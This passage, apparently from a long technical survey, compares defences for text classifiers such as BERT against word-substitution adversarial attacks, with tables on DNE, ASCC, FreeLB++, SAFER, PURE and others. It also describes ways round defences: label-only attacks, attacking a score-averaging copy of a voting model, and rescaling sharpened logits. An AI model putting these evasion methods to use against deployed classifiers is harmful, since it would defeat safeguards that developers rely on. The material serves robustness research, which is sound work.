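| "terrible" | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
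| "horrific" | 0.38 | 0.129 | 0.83 |
| "dreadful" | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| "awful" | 0.45 | −0.162 | 0.05 |

"Dreadful" lies further in the harmful direction than "horrific", but its starting weight was so small that the step did not move towards it. A random draw that gave it more weight would have moved the search towards "dreadful", so the random start makes the training examples more varied.

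DNE takes three steps and trains on the mixture from each step, always with the correct label. As with ASCC, training moves the vectors of a word and its synonyms together.

### Averaging at test time

To classify a text, DNE draws 16 random versions of it and runs the classifier on each. It samples only from the hull of each word and its direct synonyms, without the two-hop neighbours. It then averages the 16 sets of probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions. If y is the most likely category in one prediction, the weight of that prediction is

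w = Σ (p_y − p_c)³, summed over every other category c.

The cube makes the weights very unequal. With two categories, a prediction of 95% to 5% gets a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729, and a prediction of 60% to 40% gets 0.2³ = 0.008. A single sample of a review classified as positive with 95% probability would therefore outweigh fifteen samples classified as negative with 60% probability.

Every prediction takes 16 runs of the classifier instead of one. Unlike the computation for training, this extra computation continues for as long as the classifier is used, and it matters more for BERT than for a small CNN. Li and colleagues used 100 samples per text when they tested DNE on AG News.

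### Does the protection come from training or from averaging?

Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time from a CNN trained on IMDB and measured its accuracy on validation reviews:

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| No averaging (one sample) | 85.8% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Each update moves only the original word's vector | 86.2% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
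| No gradient steps | 87.8% | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| No two-hop neighbours | 86.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
| No gradient steps or two-hop neighbours | not given | 48.6% | 17.0% |

Most of the protection comes from the trained weights. Without averaging, the model still withstood the genetic attack on 66% of reviews, while an undefended CNN withstood it on 0.1% of test reviews. The version in the last row still averaged 16 samples, so averaging can't make up for weak training. The ablation doesn't include an ordinarily trained network with averaging added, which would have measured the effect of averaging directly.

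Averaging mattered much more under the genetic attack than under PWWS, possibly because the genetic attack runs the model far more often, and a model that answers from one random sample may be wrong by chance on some of those runs.

The value of the two-hop neighbours may also depend on random sampling at test time. They are meant to prepare the model for mixtures around a word the attacker has inserted, and a model that used the inserted word's own vector would never process such mixtures. The 45-point loss is therefore specific to a model that samples when it classifies.

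When the Dirichlet distribution used α = 1 for all direct and two-hop neighbours, clean accuracy was 82.4% and accuracy under the genetic attack was 78.2%. When training started from one randomly chosen real word instead of a mixture, the figures were 85% and 54.6%. Mixing the vectors greatly improved accuracy under attack, while giving close synonyms more weight mainly protected clean accuracy.

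### The original results

The main experiments compared DNE with ordinary adversarial training, the box method of Jia and colleagues, and a baseline that replaces words with random synonyms in training and averages over 16 such versions at test time. Each attack used 1,000 test texts. The table gives accuracy from the 2021 version, before and after DNE. The genetic attack ran without its language-model check, which rules out 65% of the substitutes on average. The last column shows the best of the three rival defences under that attack.

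| Dataset and model | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack | Best rival, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 90.2 → 84.5% | 1.1 → 81.1% | 0.0 → 79.0% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, CNN | 89.9 → 84.4% | 2.6 → 79.6% | 0.1 → 77.8% | 72.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6 → 87.5% | 2.5 → 84.0% | 0.2 → 82.8% | 64.3% |
| AG News, averaged word vectors | 90.6 → 89.5% | 63.8 → 89.1% | 25.7 → 88.7% | 82.5% |
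| AG News, CNN | 91.5 → 91.3% | 35.3 → 90.3% | 12.5 → 89.1% | 82.7% |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.2 → 92.0% | 48.8 → 91.2% | 11.9 → 89.4% | 78.8% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 80.9 → 79.8% | 24.4 → 76.3% | 8.3 → 71.5% | 71.0% |
| SNLI, small attention model | 81.2 → 80.2% | 23.1 → 77.4% | 8.1 → 74.6% | 70.5% |
| SNLI, BERT | 90.5 → 90.1% | 42.6 → 71.5% | 19.9 → 62.7% | 58.2% |

Under the genetic attack, DNE was more accurate than every other defense compared, though its half-point lead on SNLI with summed word vectors is well within sampling error for 1,000 texts. On AG News, its accuracy under attack was within three points of clean accuracy. On IMDB, DNE lowered clean accuracy by more than five points with two of the three models, and in those cases ordinary adversarial training kept two or three points more.

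BERT gained the least from DNE. It was ten points more accurate than the small attention model on unaltered SNLI pairs but twelve points less accurate under the genetic attack. Random synonym replacement did slightly better than DNE on BERT under PWWS, with 72.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 27.0% under the genetic attack. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT only on SNLI, so they have no results for it on long texts, where attackers can replace the most words.

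The size of DNE's lead also depends on the version of the paper. For the IMDB LSTM, Zhou and colleagues reported 77.2% accuracy under the genetic attack in 2020 and 82.8% in 2021. With averaged word vectors on IMDB, DNE tied with ordinary adversarial training at 77.2% in 2020 and led by 1.8 points in 2021. The figures for adversarial training were the same in both versions. The two versions list different α settings for IMDB, which may explain part of the change.

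In all of these tests, DNE trained on the same synonym lists that the attacker used. Zhou and colleagues also tested it against TextFooler with TextFooler's own synonym list. DNE still beat ordinary adversarial training by an average of 30.6 points on AG News and 13.4 on IMDB, but they gave no absolute accuracies. Li and colleagues later found that DNE lost much of its protection when the attacker used a different list from the one used in training.

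### Random sampling compared with worst-case search

Random sampling without gradient steps misses the strongest attacks on long texts. Suppose a classifier adds up a score over 100 words, and swapping any word for a synonym moves the score up or down by 0.1. An attacker who chooses every swap can move the score by 10, while random swaps mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1. If a review is 5 points from the wrong label, only about one random draw in three million would change its label, but an attacker could do so by changing about half of its words. With 20 words, the gap is much narrower, because the attacker can move the score by 2 and random swaps typically move it by about 0.45.

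*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* reports that ASCC beat training on random word combinations by 46.0 points under the genetic attack on IMDB, but by only 7.8 points on SNLI's short sentences. Adding gradient steps to DNE's random mixtures improved the result on IMDB by 34.6 points, because the steps move all the words in a harmful direction at once.

In return, random starts make the search need less computation and less likely to get stuck. DNE takes three gradient steps per batch and ASCC takes ten, although Zhou and colleagues published no training times. ASCC trains on one mixture per text, while DNE trains on several points along a path that starts at a new random point each time. However, DNE's gradient steps have no equivalent of ASCC's entropy penalty, which keeps mixtures close to real words. A small α starts the search near a real word, but the gradient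 can then move it back towards a blend.

The published results don't show whether ASCC or DNE is better. With an LSTM on IMDB, ASCC had 76.7% accuracy under the genetic attack without the language-model check and 82.5% on clean text, while DNE's 2021 results were 82.8% and 87.5%. On SNLI with summed word vectors, ASCC was more accurate under the same attack, 72.8% to 71.5%, but DNE was more accurate on clean text. These figures come from separate experiments, and only DNE averaged over samples at test time.

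### Does DNE guarantee anything?

DNE doesn't prove that any prediction will survive an attack. Zhou and colleagues write that training on bad points makes the model robust throughout the hull "with high probability", but they don't state or prove a probability. They also say that DNE gives no certified lower bound of the kind the box method provides.

DNE resembles randomized smoothing, a technique from image recognition that, unlike DNE, gives proofs of robustness. Smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. The proofs work because the noisy versions of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered copy, so the two images can't get very different predictions.

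DNE's samples have no such overlap. The hulls of "terrible" and "dreadful" may share some words as corners, but in a 300-dimensional space they will normally meet only in the small hull of those shared words. A random mixture almost never falls there, because it gives some weight to every candidate. Hulls overlap in the diagram Zhou and colleagues use to explain the two-hop neighbours, but largely because the diagram has only two dimensions.

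Sixteen samples would be too few for a useful proof. Even if all sixteen gave the same label, we could be 95% confident only that at least 83% of all possible samples would give that label. SAFER, a related 2020 method that does certify predictions, uses 5,000 samples per text.

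## Which defences hold up best when all face the same attacks?

Researchers tested most defences against word substitution, including ASCC and DNE, separately, with different models and attack settings. In their 2021 benchmark, TextDefender, Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and one new one under the same conditions. They fine-tuned BERT with each defence on AG News and IMDB, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes word substitutions with deliberate misspellings.

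### Limits on the attackers

Li and colleagues let attacks change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, with at most 50 substitutes for each word and 50 queries per word of text. They also required a similarity of at least 0.84 between the altered text and the original.

An average AG News text has 44 words and an average IMDB review has 208, so an attack could change about 13 words in the first and 20 in the second. Li and colleagues chose the limits on changed words and substitutes by loosening them step by step against an undefended BERT until further loosening hardly lowered its accuracy. For a text of average length, the query cap is about 2,200 on AG News and 10,400 on IMDB. The three greedy attacks averaged at most 662 and 2,372 queries, so the cap probably made little difference to them.

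It did matter for the genetic and PSO attacks, which the benchmark left out. Results from a newer genetic attack, GAversary, suggest that leaving them out made all the defences look stronger than they are. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that a CNN's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 44.3% under A2T, 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under GAversary. GAversary changed 21% of the words, compared with about 13% for the other two, and used almost twice as many queries as BAE, but it ran faster than both on small networks. These models had no defence, so the result doesn't show whether a genetic attack would change how the defences rank.

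### The results

Four of the defences in the benchmark add small changes to BERT's word embeddings during training, without using a synonym list. PGD-K takes several gradient steps and trains on the final point, while FreeLB trains on every point along the way. TA-VAT starts each word's change from stored noise specific to that word. InfoBERT adds two penalties based on information theory. SAFER and RanMASK average predictions over many altered copies of a text, which SAFER makes by swapping in random synonyms and RanMASK by hiding random words.

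The table gives accuracy in percent. "Clean" is accuracy on the whole unaltered test set.

| Defence | AG News clean | AG News TextFooler | AG News BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | IMDB TextFooler | IMDB BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Offline attack examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Offline examples with mixup | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
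| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
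| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the new defence, had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets and under TextBugger, with 55.9% on AG News and 42.9% on IMDB. But RanMASK was ahead under BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ came seventh, slightly behind the original FreeLB. Each figure comes from 1,000 texts, so it could be off by about three points in either direction. FreeLB++'s lead over SAFER on IMDB is therefore convincing under TextFooler but not under BERT-Attack, where it is 1.4 points.

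Offline attack examples doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on the short AG News texts, but added less than two points under BERT-Attack on the longer IMDB texts. This fits the earlier evidence that a fixed set of examples covers too few of the possible substitutions in long texts. Mixup added nothing here, although it had given a large gain over plain offline examples in Si and colleagues' experiments.

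ASCC and DNE fell furthest from their original results. In their own experiments, both had kept an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB near 80% under attack. In this comparison, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 19.4% with ASCC and 28.0% with DNE. Here they were defending a different kind of model, and they no longer had access to the attacker's synonym list.

### How FreeLB works, and what FreeLB++ changed

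Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, were not trying to stop attackers. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary text, and FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. For each batch of texts, the method does the following:

1. It adds small random noise δ to the word embeddings.
2. It runs the model forward and backward once. This pass gives the gradient for the model's parameters and the gradient g for the noise.
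3. It stores the parameter gradient and moves the noise a distance α in the direction that raises the loss. If the noise is now longer than a limit ε, it shrinks the noise back to that length.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 K times, then updates the parameters once with the average of the stored gradients.

Step 3 can be written as

δ ← Π( δ + α g / ‖g‖ ),

where Π is the shrinking operation. The "free" in the name refers to the parameter gradients, which come from passes that the search needs anyway. Ordinary PGD training throws them away at every step but the last.

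An attacker who can move embeddings can reach points that no word occupies, so Zhu and colleagues argued that this attacker is strictly stronger than one who can only swap words. That holds only if the limit on movement, ε, is large enough to reach the substitute words, and it usually wasn't. A typical ε was 0.01 for the whole text. Spread evenly over 200 words, that lets each word's vector move by only 0.01/√200, or about 0.0007.

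FreeLB++ removes the limit. Each step then adds at most α to the length of the noise, so after t steps it can be up to t × α long, plus the small random start. Suppose α is 0.1. With a limit of 0.01, the first step already reaches the limit and later steps can only change the direction of the noise. With no limit, 30 steps can reach a distance of 3. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. (Their paper calls these "step sizes", but its discussion of the best number of steps shows that they are counts.)

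They tested the limit separately on AG News:

| Method and limit | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K, ε = 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD-K, ε = 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD-K, no limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB, ε = 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB, ε = 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB, no limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Without a limit on perturbation size, PGD-K did as well as FreeLB under TextFooler and slightly better under BERT-Attack. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the larger perturbations rather than from FreeLB's gradient averaging. FreeLB++ was most accurate on clean text with 5 steps and most robust with 30, and both fell with further steps. Li and colleagues suggest that very large perturbations produce inputs too unlike real text to be useful for training.

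### Does FreeLB beat training on real substitutions?

Ivgi and Berant seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, FreeLB's accuracy under attack was 16.4 points lower than that of online BFF training on IMDB and 12.9 points lower on BoolQ. Training with four random variants per text also did better than FreeLB on BoolQ. On SST-2, FreeLB reached 82.1%, and training with a single random variant per text did better in about the same training time.

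However, the two studies agree where they overlap. FreeLB raised accuracy under attack by 21.3 points on IMDB in Ivgi and Berant's experiments and by 19.1 points under TextFooler in TextDefender. Training on attack examples generated offline raised it by 7.8 and 8.7 points, respectively. These similar gains are reassuring because the attack rules were very different, and undefended BERT scored 41.2% under attack in one study and 10.3% in the other.

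The disagreement is about online training with real substitutions. TextDefender did not include this kind of training, so it has no results for online BFF, A2T or ATFL. Ivgi and Berant tested the original FreeLB but not FreeLB++. Their BFF models also trained on the attacker's synonym dictionary, while FreeLB used no dictionary. Online BFF is the better choice for a developer who knows which words an attacker will use and can accept very slow training. For other developers, these studies don't settle the choice, because neither tested FreeLB++ against online BFF, its strongest competitor.

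### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs in image recognition, where Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. In TextDefender the loss depended on the method. ASCC lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy on IMDB, DNE lost 1.7, and RanMASK lost 2.8 on AG News. The methods that perturb embeddings lost almost nothing and often gained accuracy. FreeLB++ was 0.6 points more accurate than undefended BERT on AG News and 1.1 points more accurate on IMDB.

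Altinisik and colleagues studied this trade-off in BERT-small in 2022. Two of their methods perturb embeddings. PGD-AT trains on the perturbed input with its correct label, and LDS penalises the model for changing its prediction when the embeddings are perturbed. The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of four attacks, TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. Lower success rates, shown in the second and fourth columns, are better.

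| Training | MR clean | MR attack success | IMDB clean | IMDB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| A2T | 83.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 59.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 83.9% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| BERT-Attack examples | 84.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 52.6% |
| SSMBA | 85.2% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 61.0% |
| Back-translation | 85.0% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 41.6% |
| LDS | 86.5% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 71.4% |
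| PGD-AT | 86.6% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 66.2% |

Training on real substitutions made the models harder to attack but slightly less accurate on clean text. Altinisik and colleagues, like Yoo and Qi, blame the lost accuracy on substitutions that change a text's meaning. PGD-AT made the model more accurate on both datasets but gave it little or no protection on average. Its one surprising success was on MR, where it cut A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, compared with 27.6% after training on A2T's own examples.

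Altinisik and colleagues concluded that language models need training on real substitutions, whereas TextDefender ranked embedding perturbation first. The conflict is probably due to the tight limit Altinisik and colleagues set on their perturbations, 0.003. Even at a limit of 0.01, PGD-K gained less than three points under TextFooler in TextDefender. The results from Altinisik and colleagues therefore show how small perturbations affect a model, but provide little evidence about FreeLB++.

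Back-translation complicates both sides' arguments because it uses neither method and had the lowest average attack success rate on IMDB, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. TextDefender didn't test it.

### Has the ranking changed since 2021?

Three later methods each performed best in their own comparison, but nobody has compared any of the three with either of the others.

The most recent is PURE, from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. It trains on no attack examples or perturbations. BERT's last layer produces one vector for each piece of a text, and these vectors tend to share a dominant direction. Wang and colleagues suspected that attackers exploit it, so PURE finds that direction, v, for each text and removes it from every vector x:

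x ← x − (x · v) v.

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and a word's vector x is (2, 1), then x · v is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. PURE then reweights the vectors with a self-attention step that has no trainable parameters, averages them and passes the result to the classifier. The whole model is fine-tuned as usual, which took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB.

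Wang and colleagues attacked the full test sets of six datasets, using the TextAttack library's default settings rather than TextDefender's limits. CR contains customer reviews, and SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences. In MRPC the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SICK it judges how one sentence relates to another. ALS is a training method that softens labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

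| Defence | SST-2 | MR | CR | SUBJ | MRPC | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 25.3% | 2.3% | 20.8% |
| PGD | 12.6% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 46.9% | 9.9% | 37.2% |
| FreeLB | 10.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% | 44.4% | 11.5% | 28.1% |
| DNE | 10.9% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 48.5% | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| SAFER | 7.6% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 32.9% | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| ALS | 18.1% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 38.6% | 4.1% | 29.2% |
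| PURE | 30.4% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 67.9% | 17.2% | 38.7% |

PURE was the most robust defence on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, MRPC, DNE was more robust, but its clean accuracy was 73.0%, 11 points below ordinary fine-tuning. PURE's clean accuracy matched ordinary fine-tuning on MR and was 0.7 to 3.5 points lower on the other datasets.

The ranking of the older defences also changed. FreeLB beat PGD on both TextDefender datasets but lost to it on five of these six. SAFER had been the best existing defence on IMDB, but here it never added more than eight points. The comparison leaves out FreeLB++ and ASCC, so PURE leads without having been tested against the 2021 winner.

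Some of PURE's protection may come from randomness. To save time, PURE estimates the dominant direction with a randomised algorithm. When Wang and colleagues used an exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where an undefended model has 2.3%. They suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to craft. If so, part of the gain comes from giving the attacker noisy scores, and an attacker who averaged several runs might remove that part. PURE also helped less on Qwen2.5, a newer kind of model that generates text. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% on SST-2, or to 13.2% when PURE removed three directions.

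*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) does include FreeLB++ in its comparison. It follows TextDefender's settings but replaces TextBugger with PWWS and adds Yelp reviews and RoBERTa. The paper's own method, SMAAT, perturbs the single vector that BERT passes to its final classifying layer and retrains only that layer. TMD, another newer defence, moves a text's internal representation back towards the region where ordinary texts lie. The table gives average accuracy under the three attacks.

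| Defence | BERT, AG News | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, AG News | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 30.5% | 3.8% | 15.7% |
| ASCC | 32.1% | 12.9% | 15.8% | 46.1% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| DNE | 40.0% | 23.1% | 36.1% | 53.0% | 30.6% | 57.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 47.1% | 32.6% | 10.6% | 55.8% | 18.1% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 39.0% | 37.1% | 26.4% | 54.8% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
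| TMD | 58.4% | 38.9% | 35.4% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| SMAAT | 73.5% | 67.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 72.9% | 82.6% |

FreeLB++ beat SAFER only on AG News. With BERT on Yelp, it was barely better than no defence. Its BERT results under TextFooler and BERT-Attack on AG News and IMDB match TextDefender's to the decimal, so they were presumably copied and don't count as a second test. The new results are weaker, which suggests that FreeLB++'s 2021 lead depended on the datasets and on careful tuning of the number of steps.

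SMAAT's margin is very large for a method that retrains only the last layer. The encoder still turns an attacked text into the same vector as before. Retraining may have moved the decision boundary so that fewer word substitutions cross it, but it may also have made the confidence scores less useful to the attacks, which all rely on them to choose words. Attacks that don't need the scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

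Yang and colleagues tested FAT, their one-step relative of FreeLB++, on BERT. Against TextFooler under TextAttack's default settings, BERT trained with FAT had 70.8% accuracy on IMDB and 62.3% on AG News, compared with 24.5% and 20.5% without a defence. Against GBDA, a white-box attack that follows the model's gradients, accuracy was 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG News with FAT, and 0.4% on both datasets without a defence.

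## How much do the measured gains depend on the test conditions?

ASCC and DNE gave much less protection in TextDefender than in their original tests, and the change of model explains only part of the difference. Many published tests also give the defender advantages it would not have against a real attacker, such as a copy of the attacker's word list.

### Sharing the attacker's synonym list

Li and colleagues let TextFooler and TextBugger draw synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and gave the defences a separate list made from ordinary GloVe vectors. They then repeated the AG News test with the attacker's list on both sides. Undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and 23.5% under TextBugger. With the defences, accuracy under attack was:

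| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Under TextFooler, more than half of each defense's accuracy gain over undefended BERT depended on the shared list. Without the list, the gain fell from 25.8 points to 9.6 for DNE, from 19.9 to 9.1 for ASCC, and from 27.5 to 12.7 for SAFER.

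The two lists were fairly similar. Of the words in the defenders' list, 69.7% also had an entry in the attacker's list, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. If every entry were equally long, the attacker could make about half of the substitutions that the defences trained on (0.697 × 0.73 = 51%). These figures don't show how many of the attacker's substitutions appeared in training, which is what a defender needs to know. If a word had ten synonyms in the defenders' list and fifty in the attacker's, with seven in common, the defence would have trained on only 14% of the attacker's options for that word.

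Some of the loss may be due to the quality of the defenders' list, because a word's GloVe neighbours include its opposites. The loss was not always larger when the attacker's words came from a less familiar source. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model, and defences using GloVe lists gained 15.2 points (DNE), 12.1 points (SAFER) and 5.5 points (ASCC) against it.

Some defences define the problem so that the attacker and defender share a synonym list. *SAFER* (2020) allows the attacker to swap words only according to a fixed synonym table, and its proofs cover only that table. *MaskPure* (2024), which hides random words and has a language model fill the gaps, therefore warns that its comparison with SAFER isn't entirely fair.

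Knowing the attack doesn't always help much. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest to detect machine-written text in which entrants had the code that generated the attacks. The two winning teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts in the attacked dataset, but synonym substitution was still one of the three hardest attacks, with a detection rate of 61.3%.

### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

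SAFER and RanMASK can combine their predictions on the altered copies of a text by averaging the copies' scores or by letting each copy cast one vote. Li and colleagues tried both on AG News. Accuracy under TextFooler was:

| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

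Clean accuracy was the same with averaging and voting. Voting helps so much because TextFooler relies on changes in the score to choose its substitutions. Suppose a substitution lowers the correct label's probability from 0.97 to 0.75 in all 100 copies. The averaged score falls by 0.22, so the attack keeps the substitution and looks for another. With voting, the count stays at 100 to 0, so the attack abandons that word, even if one more change would have flipped every copy's prediction.

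When RanMASK hid 5% of the words and averaged the scores of the masked copies, it was only 2.4 points better than undefended BERT, so nearly all of its protection under voting came from hiding the scores from the attack. Voting added less when RanMASK hid 90% of the words, probably because such heavy masking makes the copies disagree, which lets the attack follow changes in the vote count.

Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores when comparing defences, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) does so in its main results. The same paper argues that voting can be a practical defence against attackers who depend on scores. However, an attacker with access to the individual copies can get around voting. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to attack a version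 of the model that averages scores and then use the resulting examples on the version that votes.

### Attacks that need only the label

Hiding the scores gives no protection against an attack that never uses them. Label-only attacks, also called hard-label or decision-based attacks, work backwards from a text that already fools the model. *HQA-Attack* (2024) does this in three stages:

1. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes.
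2. It puts original words back, trying first those that bring the text closest to the original, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. It replaces the remaining substitutes with synonyms that fit the original meaning better.

Against a CNN on AG News, the full label-only attack changed 8.8% of the words, while its random stage alone changed 43.5%. With 1,000 queries per text, the attack left an undefended BERT with 2.8% accuracy on AG News and a BERT trained with DNE with at most 18.6%. DNE's gain of at most 16 points is between its two gains under TextFooler, so its protection doesn't seem to come mainly from confusing searches that use the model's scores. This comparison is rough because the label-only attack had no fixed limit on the number of changed words.

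*LimeAttack* (2023) ranks words by importance without seeing the classifier's scores. It hides random words in several copies of the text, records each copy's label and fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present. The weights of this model give the ranking. The paper tests this attack and four other label-only attacks against BERT on the SNLI dataset, with 100 queries per text and changes to at most 10% of the words. The five attacks succeeded on 23% to 29% of texts against ordinary BERT, 20% to 25% after A2T training and 13% to 16% after ASCC training.

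ASCC cut the success rate nearly in half, but the test allowed only 100 queries, which is a very small budget. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, LimeAttack's success rate rose from 27.8% with 100 queries to 36.5% with 1,000 and 42.5% with 2,000. The tests of the defended models don't show whether ASCC's advantage would hold with more queries. Neither paper tested a voting version of SAFER or RanMASK, for which a label-only attack would be most informative.

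Label-only attacks have since become much more efficient. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts how often changing each word position has coincided with a wrong label, and uses the counts to guide random sampling. The paper compares LBA with other attacks on undefended models at equal query budgets. With 200 queries per AG News text, TextFooler fooled BERT on 36.2% of texts and the label-only attacks on 86.0%. With 700 queries per IMDB review, the figures were 66.0% and 88.8%. All the label-only attacks share the same random first stage, so they have the same success rate and differ in how close the final text is to the original. LBA changed 13.7% of the words on AG News, compared with 10.2% for TextFooler, and 3.9% on IMDB, compared with 4.5%. Researchers therefore no longer have to use a much weaker or much more conspicuous attack to test a defence that hides its scores.

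### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

A model that returns a single set of scores can also appear more robust than it is if it is nearly always certain. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows this by dividing a trained model's logits by a small number, the temperature. Suppose the logits for two labels are 2 and 0, so the first label has a probability of 0.88. A substitution that lowers its logit to 1.5 reduces the probability to 0.82, which the attack can detect. After division by 0.05, the first logit is 40 before the substitution and 30 after it. Both give a probability that a computer will normally round to 1, so the attack can't detect that the substitution helped. Dividing the logits doesn't change which label scores highest, so the same substitutions still fool the model.

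An attacker with access to the logits can undo this. Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that made the model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary texts, ran the attack on the rescaled scores and then tested the resulting examples on the original model. They used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the film reviews in MR. The ordinary model had 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler. The other models had:

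| Model | Ordinary attack | Attack on rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with its scores sharpened | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD-K with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC with gradient normalisation | 54.3% | 15.1% |

Gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training, made these models about 99.97% confident in their predictions. A developer could add it for other reasons and mistake the result for a successful defence. Without it, ASCC's accuracy was 15.1% under TextFooler, slightly below the ordinary model's, but three points above the ordinary model's under PWWS.

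By training with a temperature of 200, which forces the model to push the logits of different labels further apart, Raina and colleagues also achieved a smaller gain that survived rescaling. Accuracy under the rescaled TextFooler attack rose from 18.8% to 26.8% for ordinary training and from 15.1% to 27.4% for ASCC. They urge researchers to include temperature scaling in every robustness test. The defences they had not yet checked include TMD, a strong competitor in the 2024 comparison that SMAAT won.

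Random noise can interfere with an attack in a similar way. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) describes AdvFooler, which adds small random numbers to the input of every layer of a trained model, without further training. The noise rarely changes a label, but it distorts the attack's estimates of which words matter. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 36.8% to 50.1% on AG News and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB. The AG News result is about the same as FreeLB's (49.9%) and better than ASCC's (41.2%), though both of those methods retrain the model. The paper reports that AdvFooler also helped against label-only and white-box attacks. As with PURE, an attacker might remove part of the gain by averaging repeated runs, since averaging 16 runs cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter.

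### How hard the attack searches

The limits on an attack can change its success rate more than most defences do. The share of words that an attack may change matters most in short texts. *TextGrad* (2022) gives success rates against undefended BERT on SST-2 under different limits:

| Attack | 5% of words | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
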